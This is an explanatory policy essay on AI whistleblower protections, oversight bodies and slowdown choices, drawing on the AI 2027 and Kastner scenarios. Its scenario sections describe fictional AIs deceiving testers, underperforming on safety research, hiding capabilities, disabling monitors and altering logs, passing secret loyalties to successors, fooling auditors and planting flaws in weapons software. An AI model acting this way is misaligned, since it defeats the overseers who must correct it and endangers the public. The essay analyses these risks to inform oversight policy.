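California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, already protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) criticized the state's expert group for leaving this law out of its overview. The law covers all employers, including AI companies, but it doesn't protect employees who report dangers that don't violate any law.

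Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if no one has broken the law. Private-sector employees generally have no such protection, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They say most states also protect only reports of illegality, with New York as an exception. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this risk and warned a government body.

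Transparency laws close a little of this gap because they create new violations to report. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so California's ordinary labor law protects an employee who reports that her company isn't following its own. This protection is weaker when a company commits to very little in its framework, because there are fewer possible violations to report.

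### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

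The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers employees who report either a security lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI or an "AI violation". An AI violation is a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees are covered even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief is reasonable.

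The bill's text refers to a *failure to respond* to a danger, though people often describe it as protecting reports of the danger itself. An employee who goes straight to Congress, before her managers have had a chance to act, may therefore have a weaker claim than one who tells them first and is ignored. A company could exploit this by keeping an investigation open for as long as it likes. Congress could fix the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

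If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the Labor Department. If she has no final decision after 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. She can win her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and the company can't force her into arbitration first.

The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which should cover a threat like the one OpenAI made against vested equity. It less clearly protects unvested equity. A fired AI researcher might lose unvested shares worth far more than double back pay, so the protection would depend largely on whether a court counted those shares as compensable losses. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for securities fraud.

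Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found other gaps in the bill. It could leave out contractors who evaluate a company's models, though they are among the few outsiders likely to see a problem. It also might not protect employees who report breaches of state AI law, because its definition of a violation mentions only federal law. As a result, an employee who told Congress that her company was ignoring SB 53 would also have to show that there was a danger.

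Congress had not passed the bill by November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave the whistleblower bill its best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

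### An engineer finds a deceptive model

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco finds evidence that an internal model is deceiving its testers. The evidence is that the model does better at some safety research tasks when she adds noise to it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. She tells her manager, but the company keeps using the model.

The table shows what protection she would have under SB 53, under the federal bill if Congress passes it, and under EU law if she works in the company's European office.

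| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does her job qualify? | Only if she is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| What must she reasonably believe? | That the company is creating a catastrophic risk or breaking SB 53 | That the company isn't responding appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or is breaking federal law | That the company is breaking the AI Act or another covered EU law |
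| Whom can she tell? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, her manager, or a colleague in a qualifying job who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, her manager, or a colleague who can act | The company's reporting channel, national authorities or EU bodies |
| Can she go to the press? | No | No | Sometimes |

SB 53 protects a whistleblower only if her job qualifies. It probably covers someone on the safety team, but probably not someone who found evidence of a danger while making the model run faster. SB 1047, which Ball and Kokotajlo wanted as the starting point, would have covered all of a developer's employees and some contractors. SB 53 also requires the danger to meet a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard because courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it.

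She might do better to report that the company broke SB 53 itself, if it hasn't reported the deception to the state as a critical safety incident. But the law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, so if she caught the model in such a test, the company may have nothing to report. She would then need to show that the company had broken its own safety framework. If she could, California's general labor law would protect her whatever her job.

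If a whistleblower qualifies under SB 53, her company must give her an anonymous internal channel for reporting and monthly updates on its investigation. If the company punishes her for reporting, she can ask a court to stop it and to award her legal fees. These protections don't help much if her evidence doesn't convince the investigators.

Telling her manager first helps her under the federal bill, because it gave the company a chance to respond. The company would probably argue that the danger isn't specific, since her evidence is circumstantial and the model runs in a secure datacenter. Less worried employees make the same argument in defense of Agent-4. Stolen weights or a model that helps make bioweapons fit the words "substantial and specific" more easily than misalignment does. Courts might therefore protect reports of misalignment, which *AI 2027* treats as most important, less reliably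 than others.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If a company punishes an engineer after a protected report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. She can also go public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have failed to act on her report in time. However, most of the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is unclear whether misuse of a purely internal model would breach the Act. The directive also gives little help to engineers in San Francisco, where most of the relevant people work.

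Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, who goes to a newspaper.

### Secrets, false alarms and classified work

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* treats the conflict between secrecy and disclosure as one of the main difficulties in writing these laws. The American approach protects reports to officials but not to the public, so an engineer can tell the attorney general that a model is dangerous without revealing to competitors how to build it.

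This works well if officials are willing to act. In Kokotajlo's account, the president has already joined the company in keeping the secret, and the attorney general works for the president. Congress is then the most useful audience, because in *AI 2027* legislators, especially those in the opposition party, want to stop AI after the leak. The federal bill's protection for reports to *any* member of Congress is therefore more valuable than it looks, and SB 53 has no equivalent. Neither measure goes as far as Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees criticize publicly without vetting.

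Requiring whistleblowers to have proof would silence the people with the earliest evidence. False alarms are likely because the evidence of misalignment is so ambiguous. In *AI 2027*, the tools that detect deceptive thoughts in Agent-4 are known to give false positives. But officials can investigate a report and drop it, and nobody has to stop using a model just because an engineer has complained. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the federal bill requires good faith but no proof that anyone broke the law.

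An employee who expects to lose her job might also make a report to protect herself. Outsiders find such cases hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. For disputes like this, the federal bill borrows the burden of proof from a law for airline workers. The employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This favors the employee, but a company with good records of real misconduct could still win.

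Whistleblowers on classified projects are the hardest to protect. The federal bill protects only "lawful" disclosures and creates no special route for classified information. An employee who gave classified test results to someone without clearance would probably lose the bill's protection and might face prosecution. The government might classify the leading AI project once it saw the military uses, and most of the bill's channels would then become much harder to use. Congress could create a route to cleared members and staff, but it would have to do so before the project became secret.

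Tighter security can also become a reason to remove dissenters, as it does at OpenBrain. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). These rules are reasonable protection against spies, but they would be safer if they stated that raising a safety concern doesn't make someone an insider threat. The bill would also require suppliers to tell the Pentagon about acute national security risks within 72 hours, and the Pentagon to tell two congressional committees within a week. Congress would then have a source besides whistleblowers, though it would still depend on the company to notify the Pentagon.

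## Who should oversee the leading AI developers?

A warning from inside an AI company helps only if someone outside the company can act on it. In *AI 2027*, that is the job of the Oversight Committee, which the White House sets up in October 2027 after the leak. The committee makes the right decision in one ending and the wrong one in the other. Even the good ending worries the authors, because it leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

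### The Oversight Committee

The White House creates the committee by amending its 2026 contract with OpenBrain, so Congress doesn't vote on it. Officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone they trust, but back down when employees protest. The committee therefore consists of the company's leaders and several government employees. *AI 2027* describes it as a joint management committee, which fits better than the official name because the members run the project they supervise.

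The committee first has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. After researchers argue both sides, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The committee hears the same evidence in both endings, and two members changing their votes would reverse either result.

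In November, the president brings the leaders of five rival American companies into the project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It adopts four rules:

- The full committee must sign off on any change to the spec.
- The AIs give orders that the committee has formally approved priority over orders from individual project leaders, and those priority over orders from anyone else in the project.
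- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all use of the models, and so can the members' staff and AI assistants. The rule exempts consumers' conversations, but consumers don't have access to the most powerful models.

The logs are meant to stop any member from using a superintelligence to plot against the others. They work fairly well during the 2028 presidential campaign. OpenBrain's model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but nobody can consult it in secret. The members support different candidates, and they eventually agree to give both major parties the same access. The rules don't require equal access, but the members agree to it because some of them are idealistic and because somebody might blow the whistle otherwise.

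### Who checks the committee?

Nobody outside the committee can monitor its members, though they can monitor one another. In March 2028, they discuss whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself becoming too power-hungry, but mostly avoid answering. In September, voters ask the vice president, who is running for president, who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but the vice president says Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this. By 2029, even the richest tycoons rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

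The committee's fairness rules might do little to keep the election fair. In May 2028, the public gets a smaller version of the superintelligence, which has secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. The vice president, who trailed badly in March when voters were angry about AI, wins easily in November. *AI 2027* attributes his recovery to a peace treaty with China, a slower arms build-up and greater openness. But millions of voters have presumably spent the summer talking to this persuasive AI. Both candidates have equal access to campaign advice, but improving people's feelings about AI may help the vice president more, since only he is defending the government's record on it.

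In a footnote, the authors compare the committee to the Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. In the race ending, the misaligned AIs have that role. Kastner (2025) used milder language in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a later scenario for the AI Futures Project, calling the committee's extreme concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the slowdown ending.

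In the story, the White House sets up the committee because it worries about misalignment, job losses and a private company with too much power. The committee is some protection against rule by one person, since ten or twenty ambitious people who distrust one another are less dangerous than one. But the members' rules mostly protect them from each other. If every member must approve changes to the spec, any member can block a change that would give the public some control.

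### How one person could take control

The person an obedient AI obeys can most easily use it to seize power. In AI 2027's scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has a spec for its AIs that is vague about who that person is, but it seems to put the company's leadership at the top. In November 2027, some of the people in charge are fantasizing about taking over the world, although they don't put it that way to themselves. An executive thinks he has to act before the president demands the AIs' personal loyalty. The president thinks it is crazy for an unelected executive to have so much power, and that he should take it away now and work out a better arrangement later. Each is partly right about the other, which makes the situation more dangerous.

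Publishing the spec helps against this kind of takeover because everyone can see whom the AI obeys, but not against a secret loyalty, in which somebody trains the model to appear to follow the spec while it serves one person. In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive does this in the summer of 2027.

OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to realize soon what his company has and to take control of it. He has a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, so he asks it whether it could make OpenBrain's models loyal to him. It thinks it could if someone disabled some of the AI monitors, altered some logs and gave it access to certain databases and computers. He already has many of these permissions. To get the others, he uses the recent discovery of Chinese spies as a pretext and claims to be running a confidential investigation into insider threats.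 A few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams give him what he asks for. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain OpenBrain's AIs on doctored data. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow the spec, but its real goal is to advance his interests.

The president sets up an Oversight Committee later that year and takes away the chief executive's special access, but it is too late. Agent-4 scares the other members out of seizing power themselves and passes its loyalty on to Agent-5. The heads of rival companies insist that their own AIs audit Agent-5, but it is more capable than its auditors, and they find nothing wrong. Agent-5 writes hidden flaws into the software of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and promotes the chief executive on social media. One of his associates wins the 2028 presidential election, but the chief executive makes the real decisions.

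Kastner drew heavily on *AI-enabled coups* by the research group Forethought. It describes the same chain of events, in which a chief executive has his AI workforce make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him, that generation does the same to its successor, and eventually a loyal system is running military hardware. As a proof of concept, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

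### How likely is this?

The AI Futures Project's team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. Their estimates would be higher if they included small groups. These are guesses and the range is wide, but even 2% is a high chance of dictatorship.

Kastner's scenario assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power, that his company is well ahead of its rivals, and that developers can give an AI the goals they want but can't reliably check what goals it has. Kastner admits that the two halves of the last assumption don't fit together well. If nobody can reliably check an AI's goals, the chief executive can't tell whether it serves him or is using him until it no longer needs him. Kastner hopes this will deter people from trying to make an AI loyal to themselves. It should deter a careful person,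 but it may not deter the chief executive in his scenario, who is increasingly megalomaniacal.

The two dangers partly exclude each other. If alignment turns out to be so hard that it requires a government-coordinated slowdown, officials will be watching the company's internal work, which makes a secret plot harder. A chief executive's plot is most likely to succeed when alignment is easy and nobody outside the company is paying attention. Some technical measures work against both dangers. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English, which lets researchers detect both misaligned thoughts and hidden loyalties.

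The size of the leading company's lead also matters, because a company can't easily act against everyone else when several rivals are close behind. This counts against the merger in the slowdown ending, which removes the rivals. In the authors' 2026 plan, several companies in several countries instead develop AI slowly. Axios lists concentrated power among the problems that the authors expect a slower pace to reduce.

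A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the scenario objected that subtle manipulation, such as adjusting social media algorithms, would rarely be enough to make anyone dictator. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that it would multiply the odds by at most ten. If the odds of a chief executive becoming dictator without a secretly loyal AI are 1 to 1,000, manipulation would raise them only to about 1 to 100. This is a good objection to the later part of the story, in which the chief executive wins mostly by being popular. It is weaker against the hidden flaws in the weapons, which he never needs to use. Kastner regarded the scenario as one of a few plausible stories that seemed about equally likely to him, so disproving one step wouldn't remove the risk.

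### Safeguards, and who would enforce them

Kastner thinks preventing this would be much easier than preventing misalignment, if the government is worried enough. He first recommends early transparency, so that officials and the public know what is happening at the companies. By the time AIs can hide their goals and pass them on to their successors, he wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at the leading companies. He also suggests that every sufficiently powerful AI, including those inside the company, should have to follow the spec, and that no single person or AI should understand the whole security system.

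Each of these blocks a particular step in the scenario. If the chief executive's private Agent-3 had followed the spec, it would have refused to help him. If his permissions had required a second person's approval, he couldn't have collected them quietly, at least if that person was willing to say no. The rule about internal AIs is the hardest to apply strictly, because testers use models that never refuse requests so they can find out what a criminal could do with them. A company could keep such models for testing, but log every use and deny the chief executive access.

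Logging everyone's queries would be awkward for the people at the top. In *AI 2027*, the rule covers the president because he is a member of the committee. Kastner's recommendation covers all employees of AI companies, which includes chief executives but not presidents. Extending it to presidents would be consistent with the AI Futures Project's aim of stopping both presidents and chief executives from seizing power. A president would reasonably object that his questions concern war plans and other secrets. The log might then have to be restricted to a few people with security clearances, which would bring back some of the problems of relying on a small group.

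A log also needs readers who are independent of the person it covers. Employees depend on the chief executive for their jobs, and the submissive ones in the scenario are on the teams that should have stopped him. The government would therefore have to set the rule and check that the company complies. An executive-branch agency is a poor choice to read the president's logs, since he can usually replace its head. That leaves Congress and the courts, or fellow members of a body like the Oversight Committee. None of them could read so many logs without AI help. The monitoring is useless if the AI that reads the logs has the same hidden loyalty as the AI that wrote them, so it has to start while the monitors are still trustworthy.

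### A committee in Congress

Marsh wants Congress to create a Joint Select Committee on AGI, a small committee with members from both houses. It could last two years and would investigate what the AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for rapid progress. It could hold hearings, subpoena the heads of AI companies and others, obtain confidential information, and hire its own AGI specialists.

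He prefers Congress partly because he worries about concentration of power. Congress has hundreds of members with different values and skills, and they don't all leave when a president does. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees, which might take on the work, are huge and overburdened, and neither has a subcommittee focused on AI. AI also overlaps with the work of almost every other committee. A small group could handle classified material, which is difficult on the open floor, and could bring together the few members who already understand the issue.

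Marsh acknowledges that Congress moves very slowly, and in late 2025 he thought very few members understood what was coming. A select committee would do more to improve members' understanding than to speed Congress up. It could expose a dangerous project but couldn't order the company to stop, so it would still have to persuade Congress to pass a law. The two-year limit also fits poorly with his argument about continuity, because it is only half as long as a presidential term.

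Still, the committee would help in Kastner's scenario. If it had started work in January 2027, its staff could have asked OpenBrain who can switch off the monitors, who has access to models without logs, and whether anybody reviews the chief executive's permissions. They wouldn't have needed to detect a hidden loyalty inside a model, which may be impossible. By July, the chief executive would have known that he might have to answer these questions under oath. In *AI 2027*, Congress doesn't issue subpoenas until October.

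This oversight is weakest when a company refuses to answer. Congress would then have to either sue the company or ask the Justice Department to prosecute it, and a court case can easily last longer than the few months in question. The Justice Department may not help if the president is also keeping the secret. The committee would therefore need to establish disclosure requirements before companies have anything they badly want to hide.

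### Expertise in the executive branch

Marsh wants the executive branch to understand AI, since it would carry out most policies. He proposes three ways to bring in experts quickly. The government could set up a reserve corps of AI experts under the Defense Production Act. It could appoint experts directly or borrow them from universities, nonprofits and other departments. It could also create an advisory board of civilians who understand AGI strategy and alignment. He would send the most talent to the White House to develop strategy and to the Commerce Department to implement it.

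The government would struggle to hire AI specialists because even nonprofits can pay them more. Marsh suggests borrowing people from organizations that would keep paying most of their salaries. This is practical, but these officials would have two employers, and the arrangement would be a bad one if the other employer were an AI company.

He also warns against hiring only people who agree with the administration, and against placing experts under managers who don't understand AI. He says some of the people most eager to advise on AI strategy don't believe superintelligence is possible, while others want to build it whether or not it is aligned, or mainly want power. He would recruit from several fields and put the best people in small teams with a broad remit.

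A more capable executive branch might also be better at seizing control of the AI industry. Marsh considers this a minor objection, because the United States is "structurally fairly coup-resistant" and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. He may be underrating it, since in both *AI 2027* and Kastner's scenario the president uses the Defense Production Act to hand rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The objection is a reason to build expertise in Congress at the same time, which Marsh also wants.

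### What exists in December 2026

No American body has anything like the powers of the fictional committee. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models that companies agree to give it, but it can't block a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a new framework for federal reviews of frontier models, but it is also voluntary. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had hastily dismantled in its first year.

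The framework was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Confidentiality is reasonable for some test results, but there is much less reason to hide the review procedure. Unless the procedure is public, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews cover internal models or what happens if a model does badly.

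The defense department has an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which is unrelated to the AI Futures Project. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) explains that Congress told the department to establish it by April 2026. The committee must develop policies for adopting AI, assess where the technology is going, and analyze the risks and adversaries' activities. It must also meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report could help Congress understand AGI, but the law applies mainly to the government and gives the committee no authority over companies.

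On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had decided that the government should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name covers advanced AI in general. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

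- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as including "police yourselves".

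All four of these layers are sensible and could make a secret loyalty harder to create. An auditor who looked at permissions as well as test scores might have caught Kastner's chief executive in July. But he had already got around the first two layers, the monitors and the staff responsible for them. The accord gives officials no right to see what the auditor finds, so stopping him would then depend on the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

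Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will review the risks of AI and the government's systems for reporting hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements "under existing authorities", which means without new powers. It had 120 days to report, so it should do so around the start of February 2027.

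Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force would also consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, which could bring in views that OpenBrain's committee never hears. But the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it would be a weak check on either. Clayton's stated worry was also different: "The risk of not being first is high."

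The Justice Department has more power to intervene. On November 5 it announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The department could prosecute someone who stole a model, but it would have a harder time prosecuting a chief executive who used his own permissions to retrain his company's model, unless he had clearly broken a law in doing so.

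The table compares these bodies with the two committees described above.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee (fictional) | All logs of the models' use, except by consumers | Use of any model, and changes to the spec |
| Joint Select Committee (proposed) | Whatever it can obtain by subpoena | Nothing, unless Congress passes a law |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that companies agree to submit | Nothing |
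| Defense department's steering committee | Mainly the department's own information | Nothing at AI companies |
| White House accord | Auditors and directors see reports; the government has no right to them | A company's board can act; the government can't |
| Super Intelligence Force | What agencies already collect or companies volunteer | Nothing by itself; it makes recommendations |
| Justice Department task force | Evidence from investigations | Illegal conduct, through the courts |

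Congress may become more active in January 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the newly elected Democratic majorities would investigate what AI companies had done in the previous two years. Existing committees could start these investigations without waiting for a new committee. But if they concentrate on the companies' dealings with Trump, they may learn little about internal models, and Republicans will have less reason to cooperate. Marsh's committee would need specialist staff and members from both parties who want to know how close the companies are to automating their research.

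## Should a leading developer slow down once AI does its research?

The committee votes late, in October 2027. OpenBrain had automated its coding in March, and by September it had an AI that was better at AI research than any human. The authors still think OpenBrain should slow down in October, but by then doing so means giving up far more than it would have in the spring.

### Both sides of the October decision

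The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on Agent-4. They see a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their evidence includes the noise tests, the probes that detect thoughts of deception, and experiments with deliberately misaligned models. The experiments suggest that a scheming model would keep its goals through OpenBrain's training undetected. Agent-4's good test results are therefore weak evidence that it is aligned, though this doesn't show that it is misaligned.

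In AI 2027, opponents of a slowdown reply that the probes and red-teaming often raise false alarms, and that DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them.

The risk of losing the lead to DeepCent is a weaker argument against slowing down than it looks. The best AI gives a country control over the future only if the AI obeys, and a misaligned Agent-4 wouldn't obey the United States. China wouldn't have control either, because DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings. The lead matters most if the worried researchers are wrong, because a slowdown would then weaken the United States for no benefit. It also matters if OpenBrain can build a trustworthy AI in time, because that AI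 would be needed to counter DeepCent's.

The committee can decide in stages. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which half a million copies have been communicating. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They isolate copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate, so their answers contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly figured out how to read the inner workings of AIs, and has hidden this so that it can make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

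An undecided member could therefore vote for a few weeks of investigation, which a two-month lead allows, without deciding whether to give up Agent-4 for good.

### What the slowdown costs

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. At the time of the vote on slowing down, Agent-4 makes research 70 times faster, enough to produce nearly six years of ordinary algorithmic progress in a month, before allowing for diminishing returns. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, and DeepCent catches up by December.

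The president makes up for some of this with computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. The United States has 70%, but *AI 2027* assumes that the rest is too scattered, too hard to secure or already in use for critical work. The five companies could have fought the takeover in court, but their leaders accept token payments in return for a place in the merged project.

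Even if research sped up in proportion to computing power, having two and a half times as much would raise Safer-1's multiplier only from 20 to 50. So OpenBrain doesn't recover the speed it gave up, but it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model has a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

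In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Some people at OpenBrain beg for more time, because AIs wrote most of the safety case and most of the tests behind it. They don't get more time because DeepCent is close behind. OpenBrain's lead was two months, but it was able to delay for four because it had half the world's computing power and the help of a sabotage campaign.

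### How much luck the slowdown needs

Six things have to go right in those months. Agent-4's copies have to contradict one another. Safer-1's English reasoning has to reflect what it is really thinking. By January, researchers have to find a training method that produces an aligned model. That model has to oversee a smarter successor whose reasoning people can't read. China has to decide against war, and the people in charge have to refrain from seizing power. If each had an independent 70% chance, all six would happen about 12% of the time.

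The 70% is invented, and the steps aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the authors consider the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. The ending looks even more fragile because, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, as the research now moves too fast for people to keep up unaided.

This is a good reason not to treat the slowdown ending as a plan, but it does little to justify racing, which ends badly even without bad luck if Agent-4 is misaligned.

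### Slowing down in March instead

In March 2027, when AI makes OpenBrain's research only four times as fast, a two-month pause would lose it eight months of ordinary research. Later, when AI speeds up research much more, the same pause would lose nearly twelve years. Human researchers are also still useful, and even in June research would slow by half if they left. People can still check Agent-3's work, though one day of it takes them several days.

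The strongest reason to slow down in March is that OpenBrain is about to lose the ability to read its models' reasoning. Earlier models write their thoughts down as text. Agent-3 passes its thoughts from one step to the next as lists of numbers, which people can't read but which can carry more than a thousand times as much information. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has to undo this change in October, when DeepCent is two months behind and a hostile AI is running OpenBrain's security. In March, OpenBrain could still decide not to make the change. *AI 2027* describes it as a real possibility that the first AIs to automate research will still reason in mostly honest English, and says the story would be considerably more hopeful if they did.

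An earlier slowdown wouldn't solve the problem of China, though. DeepCent stole Agent-2 in February, so it is only one model behind, and a spy sends it research secrets until August. If a company slows down while its rival can still steal from it, the rival may easily keep up, so security would have to improve first.

Persuading anyone to slow down in March would also be harder. Nobody has evidence yet that a model is scheming, the public hasn't heard of Agent-3, and the president has just decided against any major action. OpenBrain's American competitors ask for rules to slow it down, but not until July, when it has too much support from the president for them to succeed. A slowdown would therefore require the least sacrifice when the fewest people see a reason for it, which is an argument for agreeing in advance on what will trigger one.

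### How much time a lead buys

Suppose two developers would progress equally fast at full effort, and one is two months ahead. The leader can delay its progress by two months without falling behind, either by stopping for two months or by working at half speed for four.

Sabotage makes a lead last a little longer. If the leader slows its rival by 40%, as the United States does in the story, a two-month lead lasts a bit more than three months and a one-year lead lasts 20 months. To make a one-year lead last ten years, the leader would have to slow its rival by 90% for the whole decade without starting a war.

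The real American lead is probably longer than OpenBrain's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well.

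In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years" of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the safety work.

| | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain's lead in October 2027 | 2 months |
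| US lead over Chinese models in late 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Lead that Plan B calls for | At least 1 year |
| Extra time that Anthropic's chief executive thinks would greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
| Slowdown that the AI Futures Project thinks would make the risk very small | Many years |

Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions, since a risk can fall a great deal without becoming very small. But they do disagree about alignment, and neither can prove his estimate. If Amodei is right, the United States could get a good part of the time it needs from its own lead, with some help from export controls and better security. If Lifland is right, no plausible lead is long enough, and the only way to get the time is for China to slow down as well. This is why Lifland and his co-authors recommend an international agreement. Their argument assumes only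 that making AI safe will take longer than the lead lasts, not that the Chinese government is trustworthy or shares their worries. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote AI 2027, told Axios that development should happen over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the government to try very hard to reach a deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

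### Plans A, B, C and D

In that fallback, Lifland is describing Plan B. Marsh described the four plans in more detail than their labels suggest:

- **Plan A:** the United States and China can each verify that the other isn't training models beyond the limits they have agreed on.
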